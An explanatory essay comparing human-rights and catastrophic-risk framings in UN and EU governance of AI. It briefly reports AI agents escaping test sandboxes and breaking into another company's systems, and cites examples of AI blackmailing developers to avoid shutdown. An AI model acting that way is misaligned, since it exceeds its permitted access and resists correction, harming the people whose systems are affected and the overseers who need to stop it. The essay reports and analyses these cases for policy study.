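# Human-rights framing and catastrophic-risk framing in UN governance of artificial intelligence

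## The two framings and the UN bodies that use them

Since 2023, the United Nations (UN) has been one of the places where governments discuss how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). The UN has no AI regulator, and its work on AI consists of resolutions, expert reports and meetings. The people who draft and speak there tend to describe the problem in one of two ways. The human-rights framing focuses on the duties that states and other duty-bearers owe to people under human rights law, and on remedies for victims. The catastrophic-risk framing treats AI as a possible source of very large harm, which governments and companies should work to prevent before there are any victims.

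For most of that time, UN texts on AI dealt mainly with rights and development. In February 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, in India for an AI summit, still named inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest human-rights risk from AI's rapid spread (Sharma, *UN rights chief*, 2026). But when he opened a session of the UN's Human Rights Council on 7 September, he said he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity (Türk, *HRC 63*, 2026). On 23 September the Security Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and from the chief executives of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Joris de Mooij describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control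 (*From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, Center on International Cooperation, 2026).

The shift was more gradual than these dates suggest. When the Security Council first discussed AI, in July 2023, China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). At a summit in Astana in July 2024, the United Nations reported, Secretary-General António Guterres called climate change and the negative impacts of the AI boom the world's two existential threats. Both remarks were part of wider discussions, but in September 2026 the Council met specifically to discuss such risks.

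Critics of the UN's record hold that its rights language left no institution with the mandate, expertise and powers to deal continuously with the danger of AI escaping human control. Defenders reply that human rights law already binds states and can apply to any AI system, frontier or not. The legal part of this dispute is whether a duty to people can cover a harm that has not yet happened to anyone. The political part is whether rights language crowded out catastrophic risk, meaning that its use reduced the attention, text or money given to that risk. Rights language may also have widened attention to catastrophic risk by giving officials like Türk a reason to take it up, or it may have made little difference compared with the rivalry between the large powers.

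### Where the framings differ

| | Human-rights framing | Catastrophic-risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts | Each person who holds rights; one victim is enough | Whole populations or humanity, including people not yet born |
| When | Usually once a violation has occurred or threatens particular people | Before any harm occurs |
| Who is responsible | States first, and companies through the laws states make | Whoever can lower the risk: developers, the states that host them, chip suppliers |
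| What evidence | Proof of a harm and of its link to an act or a failure to act | Tests of what systems can do, near misses, forecasts, expert judgement |
| What remedy | Ending the violation, compensation, punishment, guarantees against repetition | Testing, limits on development, agreed prohibitions, the means to shut a system down |

Suppose a government's automated system wrongly stops a family's benefits. This is a complete human-rights case, with a victim, a responsible state, a record of the decision and a court that can restore the money, but it is of little concern to someone focused on catastrophe. Now suppose an AI agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little oversight, escapes its test environment without harming anyone. There is probably no human-rights claim because there is no victim, but the escape is the kind of evidence needed to assess catastrophic risk,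 since it bears on what a more capable system might do.

The two framings differ most in the row on evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the body of 40 experts that Bengio co-chairs, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to decide well, but may be too late to act by the time they have it. Courts regularly face a version of this dilemma, since most of their work begins after the damage is done. Waiting for proof is much harder to defend when the damage might be irreversible and vast. But acting on weaker evidence lets governments justify restrictions by citing harms that never happen, and rights lawyers have good reason to distrust that kind of argument.

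The table describes two ways of arguing, and a single official can use both. Human rights impact assessments, which Türk recommended in February 2026, start while engineers are still designing a system, before anyone has a complaint. In September Türk asked for red lines (agreed prohibitions on certain AI behaviours or uses) and independent verification, which both belong in the right-hand column. Both framings also cover concentration of power. Türk objected to a handful of men holding almost unlimited power over AI. Bengio told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of three major threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

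UN publications also mix the two framings. *AI explained*, Dickinson's UN News explainer on the Panel's first report, lists six dangers, with loss of control fifth, between mental health and environmental impact. Readers of that list would learn that the danger exists, but not that some of the Panel's members think it could be of a different order of magnitude from the others.

### Frontier AI, loss of control and misuse

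Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A model at the frontier in 2024 is far behind it in 2026, so a rule that names particular models will soon be out of date. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI distinguishes general-purpose systems, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, from task-specific AI, which does a particular job in a particular domain. Many familiar human-rights complaints about AI, such as those about scoring welfare claimants or recognizing faces in a crowd, involve task-specific systems that almost any state can run. Frontier development is much more concentrated. By the estimates the Panel cites, the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models.

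Loss of control here means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Researchers do not agree on a definition. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese-language literature had no established definition for AI, and works from the ordinary meaning of the term. That meaning has two dimensions, both of which the definition above requires: a thing no longer runs by its set rules or by human wishes, and people lose the ability to operate and manage it.

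In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The agents had clearly left human direction, but that does not establish that people were unable to stop them, which loss of control in the full sense requires. People may merely not have stopped them for five days, so it is fairer to call the incident a warning sign.

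The causes of such a situation are also unsettled. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates intrinsic factors, which are a system's capabilities and tendencies, from extrinsic ones, such as how people use it and the environment in which it runs. The paper concentrates on extrinsic factors because researchers understand the intrinsic ones poorly. This focus is convenient for governments because they can regulate where and how people deploy a system without first determining how it works internally.

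An AI system can act autonomously without its operators losing control of it. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes an information technology professor who said that in August 2026 a Russian drone, seemingly using AI, made its own targeting decision and killed three Ukrainians. If the drone worked as its operators intended, they had handed over the decision to kill, which is a grave matter for the right to life, but had not lost control of the weapon.

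Misuse is a further category, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Security Council that the two major risks were misuse, including the development of biological weapons, and loss of control, Xinhua reported. Bengio made the same distinction in July, in a press release from the United Nations (2026), when he said that science could not guarantee against catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users". A state can prosecute someone who misuses AI, and a company can make misuse harder by controlling who gets access to a model. Access controls do little against loss of control, which may begin inside the developer's own laboratory without any outside user. Some cases will fall into both categories, for example if someone deliberately releases an agent that nobody can then recall.

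### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the collapse of vital systems. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Existential risks are therefore a subset of catastrophic risks. An engineered pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild and hold someone to account. Extinction would leave nobody to claim a remedy, so prevention is the only useful protection. Misuse of AI or loss of control over it could cause either kind of harm.

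UN speakers use "existential" more loosely than this. In 2024 Guterres applied it to the negative impacts of the AI boom in general. Shortly before the General Assembly's September 2026 session, he named three existential threats (a phrase the Center on International Cooperation noted): runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. His wording on AI had narrowed since 2024, but few people would expect deepening inequalities to end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Türk came closer to the strict sense. His examples were AI that escapes its testing environment and AI that blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, but he did not define the word either. Counting uses of the word in UN speeches would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many speakers had extinction in mind.

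### How human rights law works

Human rights law rests mainly on treaties, which bind the states that formally consent to them by ratifying them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the rights to life, privacy and free expression, among others. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers rights such as health and work. The two countries at the frontier of AI have different duties under these covenants, because the United States has ratified only the first and China only the second.

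Lawyers divide a state's obligations under these treaties into duties to respect, protect and fulfil rights. The duty to respect bars the state from violating a right itself, for instance by using AI to spy unlawfully on its critics. The duty to protect requires it to prevent others, including companies, from harming people. The duty to fulfil requires positive steps, such as passing laws and funding courts or regulators. Since private companies build most frontier AI, arguments about catastrophic risk rely mostly on the duty to protect.

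Each main treaty has a treaty body, a committee of independent experts that monitors it. The Human Rights Committee does this for the civil and political covenant. Treaty bodies review reports from states, publish general comments on what a treaty's provisions mean and, where a state has accepted the procedure, consider complaints from individuals. Their interpretations carry authority with courts and governments, but the treaty bodies cannot enforce them. Türk said in September that chronic underfunding and the UN's cash crisis endangered their work.

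The Human Rights Council is a different body from the Human Rights Committee. Its members are governments, and its resolutions do not bind states. With few exceptions, General Assembly resolutions do not bind them either. Texts that guide states without binding them are called soft law. Their content can become binding if states later write it into treaties. States did this with much of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a 1948 General Assembly resolution, through the two covenants, which were adopted in 1966 and came into force in 1976.

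### What each UN body can do

- The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, can adopt recommendations, set up new bodies and decide the UN's budget.
- The Human Rights Council, 47 states that the Assembly elects, can review countries' records, appoint independent experts and order investigations.
- OHCHR, the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, can monitor, report, advise governments and speak out in public.
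- The Security Council, with 15 members, can impose binding measures, including sanctions, when it finds a threat to international peace.
- The Secretary-General can bring a threat to the Security Council's attention, convene experts and make proposals to states.

Of these bodies, only the Security Council can impose a duty on a state without its consent, and any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision. The United States and China, the states with the most at stake, are both permanent members, so either can block it. Borenstein and Peltz reported that at the September meeting the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure.

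### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- 14 July 2023: The Human Rights Council adopts resolution 53/29 on new digital technologies and human rights.
- 18 July 2023: The United Kingdom chairs the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI.
- 26 October 2023: Guterres launches the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts.
- 21 March 2024: The General Assembly adopts its first resolution devoted to AI, on safe systems for sustainable development.
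- 1 July 2024: The Assembly adopts a resolution, which China proposed, on helping countries build AI capacity.
- September 2024: The Advisory Body's final report rejects leaving AI to "the whims of markets alone", as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported.
- 22 September 2024: Member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, with the Pact for the Future.
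- December 2024: The United States convenes the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI, by the count in Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).
- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 by consensus, the United Nations records, creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- 24 September 2025: The Republic of Korea, as president of the Security Council, holds an open debate on AI.
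- 25 September 2025: Guterres speaks at an event in New York to launch the Global Dialogue.
- 1 July 2026: The Scientific Panel releases its preliminary report.
- 6 and 7 July 2026: Governments meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue.
- 7 September 2026: Türk warns the Human Rights Council of existential risk from advanced AI.
- 23 September 2026: France convenes the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI.

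## How rights-based rules and risk-based rules differ in UN texts on AI

The General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024 use the words "rights" and "risk" side by side, sometimes in one sentence, but the Assembly mostly had not joined the two framings, because the two kinds of rule lead officials to decisions in different ways. Rights-based regulation starts from entitlements and forbids or remedies their violation, whatever the overall balance of benefits. Risk-based regulation gets stricter as the likelihood and severity of harm rise. It covers much more than catastrophes, since governments have long used it for ordinary hazards such as unsafe products.

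### The two procedures

A court applying human rights law to a government measure usually works through these questions:

1. Does the measure interfere with someone's right?
2. Does the interference have a basis in law?
3. Does it serve a legitimate aim, such as public safety?
4. Is it necessary, or would something less intrusive do the job?
5. Is it proportionate, so that the gain justifies the damage to the right?
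6. If the state has failed on any of these points, what remedy does the person get?

Lawyers call the steps from the aim to the final weighing the proportionality test. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, contains a short version, which requires any limit on a human right to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no limits, so once a court finds an interference, the state cannot justify it.

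A regulator using risk-based rules does something else:

1. Identify the hazards.
2. Estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be.
3. Sort the activity into a tier.
4. Apply the controls for that tier, from a ban down to nothing.
5. Accept the risk that remains.

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, write this as

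Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E),

where P(E) is the probability of an event E, s(E) is the severity of the harm it causes, and the sum covers all the possible events. Accepting what remains is the step with no counterpart in the court's list. A judge who finds that an interference was unjustified cannot leave it in place because it was rare.

### Police cameras that misidentify a minority

Suppose police point live face-recognition cameras at a square to find people who have committed serious crimes. (The numbers in this case and the next are invented.) The cameras scan 100,000 people a day, including 10,000 members of one ethnic minority. The software wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 members of the minority and 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. That produces 10 false matches a day among the minority and 9 among the other 90,000 people, and officers stop all 19.

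A court can settle much of the case this way. Scanning interferes with the privacy of everyone in the square, and a mistaken stop interferes with the liberty of the person stopped. The tenfold difference in error rates raises a separate question of discrimination. Catching serious offenders is a legitimate aim, and a lawyer can look up whether a statute authorizes the cameras. To show necessity, the police must explain why they could not use software with more even error rates, or have an officer compare the two faces before stopping anyone. If they have no good explanation, they lose at that point, and the people they stopped can seek compensation. If they do have one, the judges must weigh offenders caught against thousands of faces scanned, with no common unit for comparing them. Reasonable judges will differ on that, but the court will still reach a decision.

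A risk regulator has trouble much earlier, when choosing which event to assess. The chance that a given scan leads to a wrongful stop is 19 in 100,000, or about 1 in 5,000, and a 20-minute stop is a fairly mild harm, which suggests a low risk tier. But the chance that the police will wrongly stop somebody this week is close to 100%, which suggests a high one. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of risk doesn't settle which event to use, and that harm which looks improbable in each interaction can add up across people and time.

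Averaging also hides the higher risk to members of the minority, which is ten times that of everyone else in the square. A regulator can correct for this by calculating each group's risk separately, but needs a reason to do so, and the obvious one is the right to equal treatment. If better software then halved the errors, the regulator might reasonably accept the remaining nine or ten wrongful stops a day, but a court would still treat each one as a possible claim.

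### A training run that might kill a million people

Suppose a company plans to train a new frontier model, and the training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected toll is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths, but there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that no one will die, and the potential victims can't be identified in advance.

With these numbers, a risk regulator can act quickly. Almost everyone would put an activity with an expected toll of 1,000 deaths in the top tier, so the regulator would either forbid the run or require controls that make the disaster less likely. If the controls brought the chance down to 1 in a million, the expected toll would be one death. Under the formula, that is no worse than an activity certain to kill one person. Many people would disagree, and Gasiola and colleagues describe it as a blind spot of expected risk that an extreme harm can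 end up in the lowest tier if its probability is small enough.

In practice, though, nobody could give the regulator the figure of 1 in 1,000. No training run has ever killed a million people, so a frequentist, who takes probabilities from observed frequencies, might put the chance at zero. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior estimate and updates it with evidence, would put it above zero, but the result would depend heavily on that prior. If expert estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the expected number of deaths would range from 10,000 to 10. Gasiola and colleagues give the use of AI to create a bioweapon as an example of an event too rare or too far ahead to measure. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks the interpretation of risk that suits it. A company that takes the frequentist view even has a reason to collect less data, because it can treat harms it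 never observes as impossible.

A court applying the rights-based questions would not get past the first one, because the run has not interfered with anyone's right and probably never will. Spread evenly over 8 billion people, 1,000 expected deaths give each person a 1 in 8 million chance of dying, which is a weak basis for an individual complaint. The state's duty to protect life might provide a basis instead, depending on how specific a danger must be before the duty applies.

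The court's questions apply again once the state tries to stop the run. In the EU, for instance, a ban would interfere with the company's freedom to conduct a business, which the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Judges would ask whether the ban had a legal basis, whether it served a legitimate aim (saving lives plainly is one), whether compulsory testing would have been enough, and whether the ban was proportionate. They would need a risk assessment to answer the last two questions, because both depend on how likely and how bad the disaster would be. In this case, judges applying rights law would therefore examine the precaution more closely than the danger.

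"Proportionality" can be a confusing word in debates about AI because a citizen can invoke it against police cameras and a company can invoke it against a safety rule. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) concerns the company's side. Under EU law, a regulator's measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced, including any demand that a developer evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities. According to the article, regulators have few methods for judging whether such a demand is proportionate, so rules may protect too little or burden companies too much.

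### UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021

Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reports that 24 specialists wrote the first draft of UNESCO's Recommendation in 2020 and that a three-month public consultation followed. No single state sponsored the text. All 193 member states adopted the final version in November 2021, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The United States was not a member at the time. States apply the Recommendation voluntarily.

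Most of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence follows rights-based logic. It says states should assess whether a proposed AI system would violate their human rights obligations and, if it would, prohibit its use. States should also investigate and redress harms. The Recommendation rules out social scoring and mass surveillance regardless of their benefits. For decisions that are irreversible or may involve life and death, it says a human should have the final say.

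The Recommendation borrows several tools from risk regulation but mostly omits the final step of accepting the remaining risk. Where harm is possible, it calls for risk assessment and then for measures to "preclude the occurrence of such harm". It also calls on states and companies to prevent and eliminate safety risks throughout a system's life. Taken literally, this is a zero-risk standard, which no regulator of cars or medicines could meet. The passage on certification is more workable. It allows for risk tiers based partly on rights, with the level of audit depending on a system's field of use and its expected impact on human rights, the environment and ecosystems.

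The passage on safety standards is the part of the Recommendation that would help most with the dangerous training run. UNESCO's members agreed that states and international organizations should develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", and that states and businesses should support research on potential safety and security risks. Applying such a standard does not require identifying a victim, but the passage does not set a level or name a hazard. Where the Recommendation specifies elsewhere what AI might endanger, it mostly names dignity, equality, privacy, culture and the environment.

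### Resolution 78/265

The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote. The resolution covers only non-military AI. The United States led the drafting, and 55 states backed the text submitted to the Assembly on 11 March. More than 120 states backed it by the time it was adopted ten days later, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

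According to the summary in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the American representative noted the "many existential challenges" of AI, then talked about AI-generated content in elections. The resolution itself does not contain the word "existential".

| Passage | What the Assembly wrote | Logic |
|---|---|---|
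| Preamble | Improper or malicious AI could set back development, deepen inequality and bias, undercut rights, and raise the risk of accidents and threats from malicious actors | Risk, mostly to development and rights |
| Paragraph 5 | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Rights |
| Paragraph 5, same sentence | States should stop using systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights | Risk, with rights as the yardstick |
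| Paragraph 6(b) | States should encourage measures to identify, classify, test for and mitigate risks before deployment | Risk, with nothing named as being in danger |
| Paragraph 6(k) | People whom automated decisions affect should have explanations, human oversight and redress | Rights |
| Paragraph 6(l) | States should invest in risk and impact assessments to protect human rights | Risk, with rights as the yardstick |
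| Paragraph 6(n) | Those who build and use AI should share information to maximize benefits and mitigate risks, including for advanced systems | Risk, weighed against benefits |

Paragraph 5 is the strongest part of the resolution. Its first half applies to systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", whatever their benefits. But impossibility is very hard to show. The police in the invented case could reply that their cameras could be operated lawfully with better software and an officer checking every match, so compliance is not impossible.

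The phrase "undue risks" is harder to apply because it implies that some risks are tolerable, and the General Assembly set no threshold and appointed nobody to set one. Still, a minority whose members face ten times the error rate of their neighbours would have a good argument that their risk is undue.

Paragraph 5 is harder to apply to the training run. Killing people ends their enjoyment of human rights, so an expected toll of 1,000 could count as an undue risk. However, the Assembly called on states to refrain from or cease the *use* of systems that pose such risks, and the preamble lists development, testing and use separately among eleven stages in the life of an AI system. A company that is still training a model is developing it, so on a strict reading the call to stop does not yet apply. Paragraph 5 opens with the principle that rights deserve protection throughout the life cycle.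 A generous reading could stretch that principle to cover training, but the call to stop refers only to use.

Paragraph 6(b) covers design and development and contains most of the risk-based procedure. But the Assembly only "encourages" states to act under paragraph 6, where appropriate and in line with their national priorities, whereas it "calls upon" them in paragraph 5. Neither verb creates a legal duty, but diplomats choose between them carefully. The firmer wording in paragraph 5 therefore protects rights once a system is in use, while the softer wording in paragraph 6 covers the period when a dangerous training run would take place.

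In the resolution, "risk" usually means a risk to rights, equality or development where the drafters specified what was at stake. The exceptions are the preamble's brief mention of accidents and malicious actors and the general references to risk management in paragraph 6. A government worried about loss of control could rely on either, but neither distinguishes a minor accident from one that kills a million people.

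### Resolution 78/311

China sponsored the Assembly's second text, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which became resolution 78/311 on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador described the earlier American resolution as more general and China's as focused on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills, infrastructure and technology to use AI.

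The Chinese drafters reused the American preamble's phrase about "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use", but changed what follows it. In March the Assembly wrote that such conduct would "pose risks" and listed them, including accidents. In July it wrote that such conduct "could pose potential risks and challenges", but did not list any.

In the July resolution, rights appear as conditions on development. States should build AI into their national plans with full respect for human rights and act against racism, discrimination and other algorithmic bias. Risks appear alongside benefits. The Assembly resolved to harness the benefits and minimize the risks, and it encouraged states to consider both when expanding the responsible use of tools such as open-source AI. The resolution has no test for when a limit on a right is lawful and no method for grading hazards, and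 it does not repeat the call to stop using certain systems.

It mainly addresses who gets access to AI. A health ministry without computers or trained staff would find it more useful than a list of frontier dangers. But someone who wants to know whether the hypothetical training run should go ahead would learn only that states should minimize risks. Two months later, governments returned to the subject in the Global Digital Compact.

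### The EU AI Act and the dispute over trade-offs

The European Union's AI Act combines rights and risk in binding law. EU legislators defined risk much as an engineer would, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but they counted damage to fundamental rights as harm, along with damage to health and safety. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, the highest of which covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the live biometric identification of people in public places for law enforcement. The ban on live identification has exceptions, but it would cover the police cameras in the invented case unless one applied. The training run would come under a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which the Act regulates according to their capabilities.

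Much of the Act is not yet in force. Eight of the prohibitions have applied since February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025, and most other rules since August 2026. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ninth prohibition, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that the EU already regulates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the amendment only gave the EU more time and left the Act's excessive demands in place.

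Human rights critics make the opposite complaint. Leufer and Hidvegi (2024), in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, argue that the Act moved away from the rights-based approach of the EU's earlier data protection law, and that this weakens its protection of human rights. Such criticism rests on the idea that a right is a minimum the state owes to each person, while a risk tier reflects harm across a population, which lawmakers weigh against a technology's benefits and the cost of regulating it. A system could therefore sit in a low tier, with few duties on its maker, while badly violating the rights of a small number of people. They would be harmed for everyone else's benefit, which rights exist largely to prevent.

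Oxford Law Blogs (2025) observes that the EU AI Act asks companies to accept residual risk within bounds, and that its most forceful obligations are those an auditor can check, such as documentation and quality systems. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that a draft duty to reduce the risks of high-risk systems "as far as possible" was unworkable and might encourage companies to obscure where they drew the line on acceptable risk. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) adds that some risk-based approaches permit the compromise of rights while others do not. Risk tiers therefore make trade-offs possible, but lawmakers can still rule them out for some rights.

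The usual reply to the critics is that rights law also involves balancing. Gasiola and colleagues note that courts regularly assess how serious an interference is before deciding whether it is proportionate, and sometimes give it a monetary value. In one case, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data. They suggest that regulators can rank interferences with rights from slight to grave even where money is a poor measure. The Act's prohibitions also involve this sort of balancing. For example, employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

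This reply works well for rights that the law allows states to limit, such as privacy. It works less well for the core of a right, where Gasiola and colleagues accept that the harm always outweighs the system's purpose. It also overlooks that, in court, the state must justify its interference with a particular person, while a company that classifies its own product as low-risk has, in effect, done the balancing itself. The people affected may never hear about that decision.

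Gasiola and colleagues favour a compromise they call severity-first, which they think the Act already implies. The regulator first asks how bad the harm could be, and only then works out how likely it is. This avoids the blind spot of expected risk, because the training run would get close attention before anyone had agreed on the figure of 1 in 1,000. The regulator would still need an estimate, since looking only at severity would mean halting every training run for which somebody could describe a catastrophe.

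## How the High-level Advisory Body weighed rights and frontier risk

Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 for 12 months. While diplomats negotiated the General Assembly's two resolutions of 2024, its experts were preparing a much fuller account of AI's dangers for him. The body had 39 members from 33 countries, picked from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. The co-chairs were James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, a Spanish official. Other members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk; and Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who campaigns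 for digital rights.

Guterres asked for two reports. The first, due by the end of 2023, was to analyse options for governing AI internationally. The second could make detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency for AI. But the terms of reference required members to respect existing UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which left little room for an agency that could overrule governments, companies or other UN bodies.

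The UN AI Advisory Body gave its interim report (2023) and its final report (2024) the same title, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Each represents a majority consensus, and no member had to agree with every point, so neither shows what Tallinn or Dad argued for in private.

### What changed between the two reports

Human rights became more prominent between the interim and final reports. The fifth of five guiding principles in the interim report was that governments should anchor AI governance in the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals. During the consultations that followed, this principle won more support than the other four across governments, companies, academia and civil society. In the final report, members wrote that human rights must be at the centre of AI governance, and that this applied to all their recommendations.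 They also wanted international law, including human rights law, to guide decisions about which risks were pertinent. This approach works better for harms such as biased police cameras than for risks such as a dangerous training run with no identifiable victims.

Frontier risk became less prominent. The interim report's chapter on risks mentioned concern about "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI" that could threaten humanity's existence, but noted that people disagreed about whether and how to assess such threats. Later in the report, members wrote that they could not rule out rogue AI escaping control, and that the world needed to be able to monitor such dangers and respond quickly.

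They also sketched what that would involve. Within a year, an international institution could start rating existing and upcoming AI models on a scale from no risk to "untenable". After more than three years, countries could jointly maintain an emergency response capacity, including off-switches. Members compared part of this scheme to how central banks guard against financial crises, and added that it must rest on human rights principles. So in December 2023 they saw no conflict between protecting rights and preparing for a catastrophe.

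The final report's chapter on risks doesn't mention an existential threat. Its examples of problems with advanced AI are language models that make things up, heavy use of resources, and risks to peace and security. Extinction comes up only in the reflections on institutions, as a fear some people raised during consultations. Members wrote there that they did not know what the future held and had focused on near-term opportunities and risks, based on science. They did acknowledge that nobody understood AI well enough to fully control its outputs or predict how it would evolve.

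### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

Members thought that a complete list of AI risks for all time would be "a fool's errand". For the interim report they had looked at risks in three ways: by the technical features of AI, by how people use it, and by who or what is vulnerable. They chose the last as the basis for their classification. The interim version had six headings: individuals, groups, society, the economy, (eco)systems, and values and norms. The final report has four:

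- Individuals: dignity, physical and mental integrity, life opportunities, and civil liberties such as privacy and a fair trial.
- Politics and society: discrimination against groups, security, democracy, the rule of law and social cohesion.
- Economy: concentration of power, unequal opportunities, and the stability of financial systems and critical infrastructure.
- Environment: excessive use of energy, water and materials.

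The Advisory Body aimed to shift policymakers' attention from what a risk is to who faces it, where, and who should answer for it. This approach is close to the human-rights framing and has practical advantages. By considering children as a vulnerable group, members arrived at specific measures, such as compulsory child impact assessments for AI systems, that they might well have missed had they started from technical faults.

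Loss of control has no entry of its own. The nearest phrase, "loss of human autonomy", appears among threats to individual dignity, alongside manipulation and surveillance, and seems to mean losing the freedom to run one's own life. Parts of the danger appear in other entries. An AI system's interaction with biological or nuclear systems is listed under individuals, autonomous weapons under both individuals and politics, and damage to critical infrastructure under the economy.

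Suppose a hospital loses power because criminals used AI to attack the grid, because an operator trusted a faulty AI forecast, or because an AI agent shut the grid down while pursuing a goal of its own. The classification treats these cases alike because the patients are equally vulnerable in all three. But the first calls for better security and policing, the second for better operator training, and the third for controls at the company that built the agent. The same agent might also disrupt financial markets and leak medical records. A policymaker working through the headings would see these as separate problems and could miss their common cause.

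The framework's headings range from individuals to societies, but none covers humanity as a whole or people not yet born, which makes the scale of a harm hard to see. The Advisory Body described the framework as open-ended, so its members could easily have added such a heading. Near misses, such as an AI system escaping a test environment without causing harm, are harder to include because the framework classifies risks by who is harmed.

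### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

The Advisory Body also commissioned a survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. Staff invited people from their own networks and the Advisory Body's, including experts it had consulted. They kept adding names while the survey was open, partly on the recommendation of earlier respondents, and made a particular effort to reach regions that such discussions often neglect. The survey received responses from 348 experts in 68 countries.

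Respondents said whether they expected AI development and adoption to speed up, and how worried they were that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months. They then rated their concern about 14 areas of harm from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), and answered open questions about trends and who was most at risk. Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned. The table gives the results for seven of the 14 areas.

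| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% | 51% |
| States' intentional use of AI in armed conflict | 75% | 46% |
| Inequality from unequal control and ownership of AI | 74% | 48% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 42% |
| Human rights violations | 61% | 37% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, excluding weapons | 42% | 16% |
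| Unintended interactions among several AI systems | 38% | 11% |

The item on unintended autonomous actions included loss of human control over agents as an example. It and the item below it were the only two of the 14 that worried fewer than half of the respondents. Both describe a cause of harm rather than a victim. The list was based on the vulnerability classification, but the survey's designers had to go beyond it to ask about loss of control.

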